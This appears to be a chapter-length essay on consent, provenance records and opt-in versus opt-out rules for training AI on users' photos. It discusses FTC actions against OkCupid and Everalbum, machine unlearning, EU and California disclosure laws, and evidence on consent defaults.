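The app gives the photo an identification number when Joanna uploads it, and stores the version of the terms she saw, because the company may rewrite them next month. When an engineer copies the photo into a training set, the number is copied with it. The team that trains the filter records which version of the set it used. If any of these records is missing, the company can't trace the photo past that point. For example, if an engineer crops Joanna's face and saves it under a new name, a search for her number won't find that copy.

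Keeping provenance records creates a privacy risk. The company can act on Joanna's withdrawal only if it can still connect her to the photo, so the record is personal data that could leak. The company also has to keep some trace of her request after deleting the photo, or restoring an old backup could put the photo back into the next training set.

The record is good evidence of the date, the wording Joanna accepted and what happened after she withdrew. It can also help settle the scope of her consent, though the wording alone doesn't do that, as the Pokémon Go licence showed. It can't establish that she understood the wording or agreed freely, which valid consent also requires, because a tap looks the same in a database whether the person thought hard or was trying to get rid of a pop-up.

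Records are better at exposing bad consent than at proving good consent. If the log shows that Joanna spent two seconds on the upload screen and never opened the policy, she didn't read it. Ten minutes on that screen wouldn't prove that she did, because she may have been doing something else. A stored copy of the screen would also show whether the app offered a switch for training and how it was set by default, which matters to anyone who judges a company by the options it gave people. The record contains no terms agreed to by the second person, whose face is in the background, so somebody should ask why that face is in the corpus.

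### Four schemes for documenting training data

Most existing schemes describe whole datasets, not single photos. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audits published datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of licences were missing and error rates were above 50 per cent. These detailed audits cannot cover a photo app's private collection unless the owner publishes it, as Google did with Quick, Draw! doodles. A dataset's licence also covers only what its compiler allows others to do, which may bear little relation to what the people whose data it contains agreed to.

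The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published version 1.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. The standards define a common set of labels for datasets, covering origin, collection dates, intended use, licence and where to find the consent documents. A photo app could use them for its own users' data. But the standards are voluntary and mainly help one business judge another's data. A buyer who follows the label to the consent documents may find a careful explanation or only a link to the privacy policy.

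The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, with a section on user data. In it, companies must state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products in general terms. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026.

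California's AB 2013 applies to developers that offer Californians generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It therefore covers many cartoon filters that the European template leaves out. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics developers must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. Consent isn't one of the topics, so a developer could address all twelve truthfully without mentioning what users had agreed to.

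The summaries can be very broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI, in its California disclosure, lists information from users along with public material, data from partnerships and synthetic data. A ChatGPT user who made an action figure of themselves can learn from the disclosure that users are one source, but not whether their picture was included.

Elon Musk's company xAI objected even to this much disclosure and sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and in March a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued. That ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes. An appeals court heard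 xAI's arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

| Scheme | Does it reach an app's own users' data? | Level of detail | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Initiative | Only in published datasets | Sources and licences of each dataset | Independent research |
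| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Yes, if the company adopts them | Origin, dates, intended use and location of consent documents | Voluntary |
| EU template | Yes, for general-purpose models | General description of the products that supplied the data | Mandatory for new models |
| AB 2013 | Yes, for generative AI offered to Californians | High-level summary on twelve topics | In force, with an appeal pending |

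None of these schemes would tell Joanna whether a company had trained on her selfie. The public summaries required by the two laws give journalists and regulators a useful starting point, but they can't replace a company's internal record of individual photos. Both laws also have a gap that matters a good deal for photo apps, because the maker of a model that only recognises faces would probably not have to publish a summary under either. Such a model doesn't generate anything and is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

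### OkCupid and Clarifai

Clarifai made models of that kind. In September 2014 its founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to OkCupid co-founder Maxwell Krohn that the dating site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave the company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information.

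According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Clarifai got the photos without paying for them, providing services in return, or signing a formal agreement, and OkCupid put no restrictions on how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy to share personal information only with certain kinds of recipient, such as service providers and business partners, or after giving users a chance to opt out. Clarifai was not one of the permitted kinds of recipient, and nobody gave users a chance to opt out.

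Even a user who had studied every line of the policy would have been wrongly reassured, so the problem wasn't that people failed to read the terms. No theory of consent discussed so far would count that user as having agreed to the transfer.

A 2019 New York Times article revealed the transfer. OkCupid told users who asked about it that it had not released their information to Clarifai. The FTC investigated, and in May 2022 it petitioned a court to make OkCupid's owner, Match, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. With a proper transfer record, investigators could have quickly established what instead took them years, although a company willing to deny the transfer might not have kept one.

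On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement in which the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids them to misrepresent how they handle OkCupid users' data, and expires after 20 years. They must also report on their compliance and keep records of privacy complaints. They don't have to pay anything, tell the users whose photos they shared, or get the photos back. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike this order, many earlier FTC privacy orders required a continuing compliance programme and notice to users.

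The FTC imposed no fine because, as Reuters reports, it had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged. Under the law it used, a company generally risks a fine only when it breaks an existing order. In a 2021 letter answering a public comment on its order against the maker of Ever, an earlier photo app, the FTC wrote that it was still urging Congress to allow penalties for first offences.

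Clarifai deleted the data anyway and certified to the FTC on 7 April that the photos were gone. On 16 April, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai was not a defendant, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

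The deletion was welcome, but it came more than eleven years after the transfer. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that it is also not known whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive elsewhere. A face-recognition model from 2014 would have been badly out of date by 2026, so Clarifai probably lost very little by deleting one. If it had already used the model to win customers or improve later products, it kept those benefits.

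A worse problem with the legal theory behind the case is that enforcing only what companies write in their policies gives them a reason to write vague ones. OkCupid got into trouble because it broke a fairly specific promise in its policy. Joanna's app reserved the right to develop its partners' models, so it could give her selfie to a similar company without breaking any promise in its own.

### The Everalbum order

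The FTC had demanded more in 2021 from Everalbum, the maker of Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. In 2017 Ever introduced a feature, on by default, that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four new datasets. It used technology developed from one of these in the app and in face-recognition services it sold to businesses. It also kept users' photos after they closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

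The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete its *face embeddings*, or numerical descriptions of faces, unless users had expressly agreed to them. In the same 90 days, it had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from users of its Ever app. It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

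The order also required the company to get express agreement from its American users before training face-recognition software on their biometric information. It would first have to explain all the purposes it would use the information for, in a prominent notice separate from its privacy policy and terms of use. These requirements would not guarantee that users understood, but they would rule out Joanna's upload screen.

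*Model deletion* means destroying a model, along with its training data, because of how its maker obtained that data. According to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), the Everalbum settlement appears to be the first in which the FTC required this for data obtained through unfair or deceptive practices. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called it an "important course correction". According to JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built with the data. Everalbum had to delete its models but paid no fine, and OkCupid faced neither penalty.

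Everalbum seems to have recovered well. It closed Ever in September 2020, before the settlement, and took the name Paravision. In a compliance report from about 2022, Paravision confirmed it had deleted everything the order covered and stated that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on Ever's data. It also described that technology as among the highest ranked in the world in independent tests. The FTC agreed to make the report public after comments from an advocacy group, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

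So losing its models did not ruin the company. It had time to find other photos, and a small firm could still start again in face recognition. One company's account of its own compliance isn't strong evidence of how model deletion affects companies in general, but it does count against the idea that deletion must put a company out of business.

### Why deleting a photo leaves the model unchanged

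OkCupid's users never permitted the transfer, but even people who properly agreed to training may change their minds. A right to withdraw is valuable because people often learn what a company does with their data only after handing it over. This is partly why Cofone argues for a right to erasure.

The trouble is that a trained model doesn't look anything up in its training photos. Suppose a very simple portrait filter stores only the average distance between the eyes in 1,000 faces, which is 62 millimetres. Joanna's eyes are 72 millimetres apart. Deleting her photo leaves the stored average at 62, but in this case the company can correct it exactly:

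(1,000 × 62 − 72) ÷ 999 ≈ 61.99

A neural network has no such formula, because each small correction during training depends on all the earlier ones. Joanna's face slightly changed the network, which changed the correction made from the next batch of photos, and so on through millions of steps. The company can't subtract her contribution because it was never stored separately.

Whether this matters to Joanna depends partly on what remains. One selfie among millions usually, but not always, leaves only a faint statistical trace. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues got the image generator Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, including photos of named people. They searched among the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data, so a selfie uploaded once is at much less risk.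 Joanna might also object because she doesn't want to have helped, as the Pokémon Go player De Hingh did, and that objection would hold even if the trace were small.

Under the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. This also seems roughly right morally. If Joanna validly agreed in March and withdrew in August, the company should stop using her photo, but it did nothing wrong when it trained the filter in April. Her claim to have the filter destroyed is much weaker than an OkCupid user's claim against Clarifai's models, because that user never gave permission. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that regulators may be able to order a company to erase a model it developed by processing data unlawfully.

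### Retraining and machine unlearning

The certain way to remove Joanna's influence is to delete her photo and retrain the model from scratch on the rest of the data. *Machine unlearning* covers methods that aim for the same or a similar result with less computation.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed preparing for withdrawals before training starts. The company splits its data into parts called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. When Joanna withdraws, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained her photo. If it saved checkpoints, it can restart from the point just before her photo came in. On two fairly simple tasks, this method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and on a harder image-recognition task it was 1.36 times as fast.

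The savings shrink when many people withdraw. If requests fall randomly across *S* shards, the share of shards that *K* requests can be expected to affect is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

With 20 shards, one request affects 5 per cent of them, ten requests about 40 per cent, and sixty requests about 95 per cent. A popular photo app could receive sixty requests in a morning. Using more shards helps, but each small model then learns from fewer photos and is likely to be less accurate. The method also needs a record of which shard holds each person's photos.

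Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Are We Making Progress in Unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a large test of these methods on a model that guessed people's ages from their faces, as a photo app might. Nearly 1,200 teams competed to make the model forget some of the faces it was trained on. The best entries beat earlier methods but still fell short of retraining from scratch.

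It can also be hard to tell whether a model has lost information or merely stopped producing it. In *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that after unlearning by methods meant to preserve their other abilities, language models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers compressed the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding undid most of the changes.

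These tests are about two years old, and newer methods may do better. They also concern different kinds of model, so the 83 per cent figure is weak evidence about a portrait filter. But a company that says it has "unlearned" someone's face should have to explain which method it used and how it checked. For now, retraining without the photo is the only method whose result is easy to defend.

### What it costs to delete a model

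Retraining a small filter may take only a few hours of computing, but retraining the largest models is expensive. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million. Businesses that built products on the deleted model have to replace it, and people who gladly contributed their data lose what they helped to make.

It would make little sense to pay $40 million each time someone withdrew one photo. But companies replace their models regularly, and it costs almost nothing to leave Joanna's photo out of the next version. When someone withdraws consent that was valid, a fair rule might require the company to stop using the photo at once, exclude it from all later training, and retire the old model by a fixed date. Without a deadline, the company could keep the old model running for years while claiming that a replacement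 was imminent.

Deleting a model built on data taken by deception is partly meant to deprive the company of what it gained. If the company can keep the model after returning the photos, it still benefits from breaking its promise. But the size of the loss doesn't depend on how much of the training data was improperly obtained. Everalbum had to destroy any model developed even "in part" with Ever users' data. Under that rule, a few thousand improperly obtained photos could in principle require destroying a model trained on a billion others. A regulator has to decide whether that is proportionate, and might reasonably accept retraining without the photos instead.

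It is also unclear where deletion should stop. Suppose a company has a model trained on faces it should not have used. It uses that model to label a million new photos, then trains a second model on those labels. The second model was not trained on the original faces, but its labels came from a model that was. The Everalbum order might cover the second model, depending on how a court read the words "in part". Someone could also copy a model file before swearing that the model had been deleted.

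### Do records launder bad consent?

Solove fears that a documented "yes" emboldens companies, and a provenance record could make this worse by carrying that "yes" from one company to the next. Joanna's app sells her selfie to a data broker, along with a spreadsheet that has a column headed "consent obtained". The broker sells both to a model developer, who sees a "yes" in every row but can't see that Joanna spent two seconds on the upload screen. Nobody has lied, and the developer can honestly tell a journalist that everyone in the corpus consented.

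After Ever, Paravision trained on public datasets, photos of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts required them to obtain consent. This is better than using customers' photos without telling them. But Paravision can't learn from a supplier's contract what the people in the images understood when they agreed, or whether they could easily have refused. Public datasets may also contain the faces of people who were never asked for consent.

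The best reply is that every remedy in this section depends on records. Joanna can't withdraw a photo if the company can't find it. The FTC could order Everalbum to destroy particular models only because someone could work out which ones were built using Ever's photos. OkCupid's 2014 privacy policy, a record of what it had promised, was central to the case against the company. If critics of consent persuaded companies to stop keeping such records, the companies would benefit most.

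That reply is right about remedies, but it doesn't show that a well-documented corpus is legitimate. A column marked "consent obtained" records only somebody's conclusion. With a copy of the upload screen, the settings and the date, an outsider can check that conclusion and may reach a different one. Companies should therefore include this evidence whenever they sell the data.

Companies have a reason not to keep records that could be used against them, so regulators would have to penalize missing records. The broad wording of the Everalbum order suggests how. A company that can show which models were trained on the disputed photos should have to delete or retrain only those models. If it can't, a regulator could presume that every model that might have been trained on the photos is affected, unless the company proves otherwise.

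## Opt-out, opt-in and rules that do not rest on consent

Under an *opt-out* rule, a company uses people's data unless they object, while under an *opt-in* rule it uses the data only if they agree. A photo app can follow either rule with the same settings switch, changing only whether it starts on or off. That default can determine whether millions of people's data ends up in a training corpus.

### Ten million users and one switch

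Suppose a cartoon-portrait app has 10 million users and a setting that allows their photos to be used for AI training. Ten per cent of users want to contribute and will turn the setting on if it is off. Another 10 per cent object and will turn it off if it is on. The remaining 80 per cent leave it as they find it, because they don't care, haven't seen it, trust the company, or plan to deal with it later.

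The corpus contains photos of 9 million people under opt-out and 1 million under opt-in. The users and their opinions are the same in both cases, so the size of the corpus is not evidence of what the 8 million people included only under opt-out want. A company using opt-out would be wrong to claim that 90 per cent of its users agreed, just as a critic would be wrong to claim that 90 per cent refused under opt-in.

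Each rule makes a different kind of mistake, depending on how the 8 million would answer if someone explained the training and asked them to say yes or no.

| Share of the 8 million who would say yes | Unwilling people in the opt-out corpus | Willing people missing from the opt-in corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 million | 2 million |
| 50% | 4 million | 4 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 7.2 million |

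If both mistakes are equally bad, opt-out is the better guess whenever more than half would say yes. But using an unwilling person's face is usually worse than missing a willing one's. Call the willing share *q*, and suppose the first mistake is *k* times as bad as the second. The opt-out mistakes then add up to 8(1 − *q*)*k* and the opt-in mistakes to 8*q*, so opt-out does less harm only if

*q* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

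If *k* is 3, more than 75 per cent of the silent users would have to be willing, and if *k* is 9, more than 90 per cent. *k* is probably close to 1 for doodles of bicycles. It is higher for faces, partly because a company can ask someone again later but can't easily remove a face from a trained model.

A company can ask every user to choose, with no default, instead of guessing what they want. This takes each user a few seconds, and their answers will still depend on how the company asks.

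### What happens when the default changes

The largest test of a default in consumer apps was Apple's change to ad tracking in April 2021. Before then, apps on Apple devices could track people across other companies' apps unless the user found a setting and changed it. Apple then required each app to ask first. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analysed billions of ad impressions and found that the trackable share of Apple traffic in the United States fell from 73 to 18 per cent. Trackable impressions sold for 51 per cent more than others, so the change cut publishers' ad revenue from Apple users by an estimated 21 per cent.

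The 18 per cent is a share of ads shown, not of people who said yes, and it includes traffic from minors, whom apps may not ask, and from apps that never asked anyone. Industry figures for people's answers are higher and vary a lot. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports an estimate from the analytics firm Adjust of 25 per cent overall and up to 30 per cent in games. IT Brief UK reports 2025 figures from a different firm of 47 per cent in Germany and just under 51 per cent in France. Apple also reversed the default at the same time as it put the question in front of people who had previously had to look for it. The 55-point fall is therefore good evidence that the two changes together had a very large effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the default.

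Even when an app has to ask for consent, the wording affects how many people agree. Apple requires other companies to use one prompt but uses a different one when it asks people to accept personalised ads in its own apps. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed the two prompts at random to 11,000 American and British adults, and agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt required of other companies.

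Research on cookie banners has produced similar results. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments on a German shopping site that, as Kraft and colleagues summarise them, involved 82,890 visitors. Depending on the banner's design, 4 to 42 per cent of visitors responded to it, and 67 to 83 per cent of those who responded gave consent. The site could therefore have reported 83 per cent consent when at most about 35 per cent of all visitors (83 per cent of 42 per cent) had agreed.

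*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) tested eight consent banners on 40 Americans. The overall consent rate was 55 per cent, but it was 77 per cent for banners with no refusal button on the first page. The sample was small, but *SoK* (2023), a review of the research, also concludes that removing that button raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points.

The closest match to the invented photo app comes from a 2023 study described in *Senseful Consense* (2026). Of the visitors who saw a cookie banner, 68 per cent ignored or closed it, 25.4 per cent accepted everything, 5.3 per cent rejected everything and 0.4 per cent opened the detailed settings. The consent rate is about 93 per cent if ignoring or closing the banner counts as agreement, and about 25 per cent if it counts as refusal.

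There is less evidence about opt-out settings for AI training. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), users complain that chatbots train on their conversations by default and that the setting is hard to find. One pointed out that ChatGPT's setting had been renamed but the guides still used the old name. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed people who discuss their feelings with chatbots, which gives them more reason than most to look for such a setting. Of those asked about a training opt-out, 14 per cent had used one in these conversations. The other 86 per cent did not necessarily agree to the training. One participant said, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained", and others couldn't tell whether their chats would train a private copy of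 the model or the one everyone uses.

Defaults that protect people also stay in place. Website owners can tell AI companies not to train on their pages, usually with a line in a file called robots.txt, but web-hosting firms and online shop platforms often write that file for them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million sites in five European countries. The opt-out appeared on 60 to 95 per cent of a vendor's sites when its template included it by default, and on at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on. Vendors attract different customers, which may explain some of this large gap, and the opt-outs protect copyright, not personal data. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent of all opt-outs came from vendors' defaults, and it would be wrong to count these as objections from shop owners, who may not know the file exists.

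Similarly, an opt-in app protects its users by keeping their photos out of training by default, but that default doesn't show that they object.

### Legitimate interest and the Cologne ruling

Under the GDPR, silence doesn't count as consent, so a company that wants an opt-out system in Europe needs another legal basis, usually its *legitimate interests*. This basis applies only if the company needs the data for those interests and people's interests and rights don't outweigh them. People then have a *right to object* on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

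A corpus collected this way can be lawful, but the company can't defend it by saying that people consented, because it has argued that it doesn't need their agreement.

In 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on what adult Europeans had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, unless they objected. According to the Hamburg data protection authority (2025), the data included photos, videos and comments from past years, and Meta would also use it outside its own networks, to train its Llama language model. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association argued that anything an AI system has absorbed "can only be retrieved with difficulty".

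The court refused on 23 May, even though the posts might include sensitive information and data about children, such as pictures adults post of their children. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes Meta's interest as the economic one of developing and marketing a new AI product. According to commentary on Mondaq, the court took into account that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and told users of their right to object.

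The law firm Freshfields (2025) wrote that the court had "convincingly dismissed" the application, but Germany's data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The decision was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts.

The Cologne case is also only modest help to a playful app, because it concerned posts that anyone could already see. People who send a selfie to a cartoon filter haven't published it, and they expect a cartoon back. That expectation counts in the balancing, so a photo app would have a harder case than Meta had, particularly if it buried the notice about training in its privacy policy.

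### Article 88c and its return

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write the practice into the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI if they met certain conditions. One condition, in draft Article 88c, was an unconditional right to object, so people would not have had to give a reason.

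The Council of the EU, which represents the member states and has to agree on the law with the Parliament, rejected the article in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. The EU's data protection bodies had been less strict and were willing to accept the article with safeguards. The Council's June draft still left it out and kept only a weaker version in the preamble, according to the law firm Noerr. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) called this "the wrong signal" and argued that having to rely on consent for training was barely workable.

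About six months after the article was "definitively" removed, the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 on a negotiating position that brought it back as Article 88bis. It would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Training data could include health data and other sensitive categories only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output.

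Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, called this a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI*, a statement from the group he founded. The statement says that the text automatically assumes that companies' interests prevail, which is an overstatement if the balancing test remains. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues more carefully that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. A judge who reads that the law expressly allows training on this basis may well start from that presumption.

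In its statement, Schrems's group also dismisses the safeguards as repeating existing rights, which is partly true. The Council refers to the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed. But according to KIberblick, the right would apply to all AI processing, whatever legal basis the company chose. That would be a real gain for users of playful apps, because people currently can't use the right against a company that relies on a contract with them, as FaceApp did in its European policy.

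None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had pressed for looser rules than the others would accept. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the Parliament's two lead negotiators are far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says there are no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation. They have over 1,500 amendments to work through. Until the institutions agree, companies must justify their use of data under the existing GDPR.

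### Illinois and the bills in Congress

Illinois's biometric privacy act works as an opt-in rule. Before a company collects people's biometric identifiers, it must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get a written release from them. People can sue on their own, without a regulator, for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under the act over its face-tagging feature.

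Since 2024 the act has expressly accepted electronic signatures on written releases, so a portrait app can show the required facts on a screen and ask users to sign there. Users may not read the screen, but it at least shows them the purpose before the app measures their faces, which most privacy policies don't do.

The act covers only biometric data, but two bills in Congress have covered personal data more broadly. The AI CONSENT Act, which Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced in March 2024, would have required companies to get people's express informed consent before training AI on their data, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for using their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without express prior consent. Under either bill, the photo app's switch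 would have to be off by default.

### The case for opt-out

Supporters of opt-out argue that it produces more representative data. Suppose half of the app's 10 million users are under 40, and 15 per cent of them opt in, compared with 5 per cent of older users. The opt-in corpus contains data from 750,000 younger people and 250,000 older ones, and a filter trained on it may draw older faces badly. Under an opt-out rule, if a tenth of each group opts out, the corpus contains data from 4.5 million people in each.

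The company can correct that imbalance by using 250,000 photos from each group, but not differences it doesn't know about. If people with facial scars rarely volunteer, the filter will learn little about scars, however carefully the company balances the ages. This is a serious problem because a filter that fails on some faces harms people who had no say in the matter. It is less serious if half a million varied photos are enough, as they may be for a cartoon filter.

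Opt-out also requires action only from people who object, so it can save users time overall if objecting is quick. But suppose a clear question takes ten seconds to answer and the opt-out switch takes five minutes to find. Asking all 10 million users would take about 28,000 hours of their time, while the million who object would spend about 83,000 hours finding the switch. Opt-out can therefore save the company work by shifting it to the people who mind most, who then have to do it again for the next app.

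The argument from convenience is much stronger for data that a company collected long ago from people who have since closed their accounts. A playful app can ask its users for consent while they wait for their cartoon.

### The case for opt-in

The main argument for opt-in is that leaving a setting unchanged doesn't amount to agreeing to what it does, and the evidence on defaults supports this. Opt-in requires each user to do something that could express agreement, though it doesn't require every user to be well informed.

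*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in for training on private messages and stresses that opting out only affects the future. If someone notices an opt-out switch after a year, that year's photos are already in the training corpus, whereas an opt-in rule would have kept them out until the person agreed. The paper also recommends separating permission to train from permission to use the AI feature, and asking people again from time to time.

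Requiring opt-in does not fix a badly designed consent request. All the banner experiments used opt-in consent, and design choices still changed the results by 20 points or more. An app can technically ask for consent by showing a large, bright "Continue" button beside a small, grey "Manage options". The rule should also require that refusing take no more effort than agreeing and that users who refuse still get the portrait.

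### What people give when someone asks properly

Sony's AI research division published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who gave informed consent, were paid, and can withdraw their images later. FHIBE shows what a company can collect with consent, although companies often object that opt-in would leave them with too little data. Researchers use the collection to test whether image software works equally well for different groups. In one test, some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", which the researchers traced partly to a greater variety of hairstyles.

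FHIBE suggests that a dataset gathered with consent can be diverse, since Sony recruited people for variety. But the opt-in corpus of the invented photo app would contain about 500 times as many people. FHIBE is also mainly for testing models, which needs far fewer pictures than training them from scratch. The cost also rises with each person, because someone has to recruit, pay and check them. If that cost $100 per person, 2,000 people would cost $200,000 and a million people would cost $100 million.

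A playful app wouldn't have to pay most of those costs. It already has the users and their photos, and adding a consent question costs almost nothing. The risk for the app is that users will refuse.

A Swiss experiment suggests that this risk may be smaller than companies fear, at least for some purposes. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming ballots. After using it, 205 participants decided whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Although political questions are sensitive, 91.7 per cent agreed. Many said they wanted to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research.

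The two researchers also varied how they asked for data. Some participants saw a label, modelled on food labels, that summarised where the data would go. Others got a dashboard for limiting its use. Neither detectably changed the donation rate, though with nine in ten donating there was little room for an increase. The dashboard made people feel more in control, and they used it to restrict what could happen to their data.

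The 91.7 per cent should not be applied to a cartoon app. People who volunteer to test a civic chatbot are probably keener on such projects than most, and they were contributing to a non-commercial project that they had reason to trust. A company whose plans include face recognition for unnamed partners should expect fewer users to agree. If it keeps its switch on by default for that reason, it is relying on a setting that it expects many users would not choose.

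### Rules that apply whatever people agreed to

Under both opt-in and opt-out, whether a company may train on data depends on the user's choice or failure to choose. Lawmakers can also limit what companies do with data regardless of what anyone agreed to. People in the background of a selfie, who never see the setting, have more to gain from such rules than from either default.

One approach is to require every use of personal data to be fair and reasonable. Canada's privacy law for businesses allows them to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, even if the customer consented. In 2021 Canadian regulators applied this test to Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet for a face-recognition service, and found its purposes inappropriate. A review of Australia's Privacy Act proposed a similar test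 in 2023. Training a portrait filter on users' selfies might well pass such a test, while licensing the same selfies to a face-recognition firm would probably fail.

The problem with a standard of reasonableness is that fair-minded people apply it differently. The Cologne court and the German data protection commissioner weighed the same interests in the same plan and reached opposite conclusions. A company may not learn whether its training was allowed until years later, when the model is already in use. Guidance and decided cases would reduce the uncertainty, but a small developer would have to work under it in the meantime.

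Solove's *duty of loyalty* would make companies put users' interests before their own. The American law professor Jack Balkin defends a similar duty by comparing online companies to doctors and lawyers, who also learn a great deal about people who depend on them and may not use that knowledge against them. Under such a duty, it would matter less whether Joanna had read her cartoon app's privacy policy, just as patients rely on their doctors without studying terms of service.

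Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, replied in 2019 that the comparison fails because a doctor can earn a living by treating patients well, whereas a company whose business depends on exploiting users' data can't be loyal to them without abandoning that business. The company's directors also have duties to shareholders. Much commercial training would have to stop if courts enforced the duty strictly, but otherwise companies could call themselves loyal and carry on as before. The duty looks more promising for apps that earn their money from subscriptions, because they can train a better filter for the people who pay for it.

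*Bans on particular uses* are clearer because applying them doesn't require deciding whether a user's tap counted as consent. The EU's AI Act prohibits building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security cameras. Illinois's biometric act forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric identifiers, even with a signed release.

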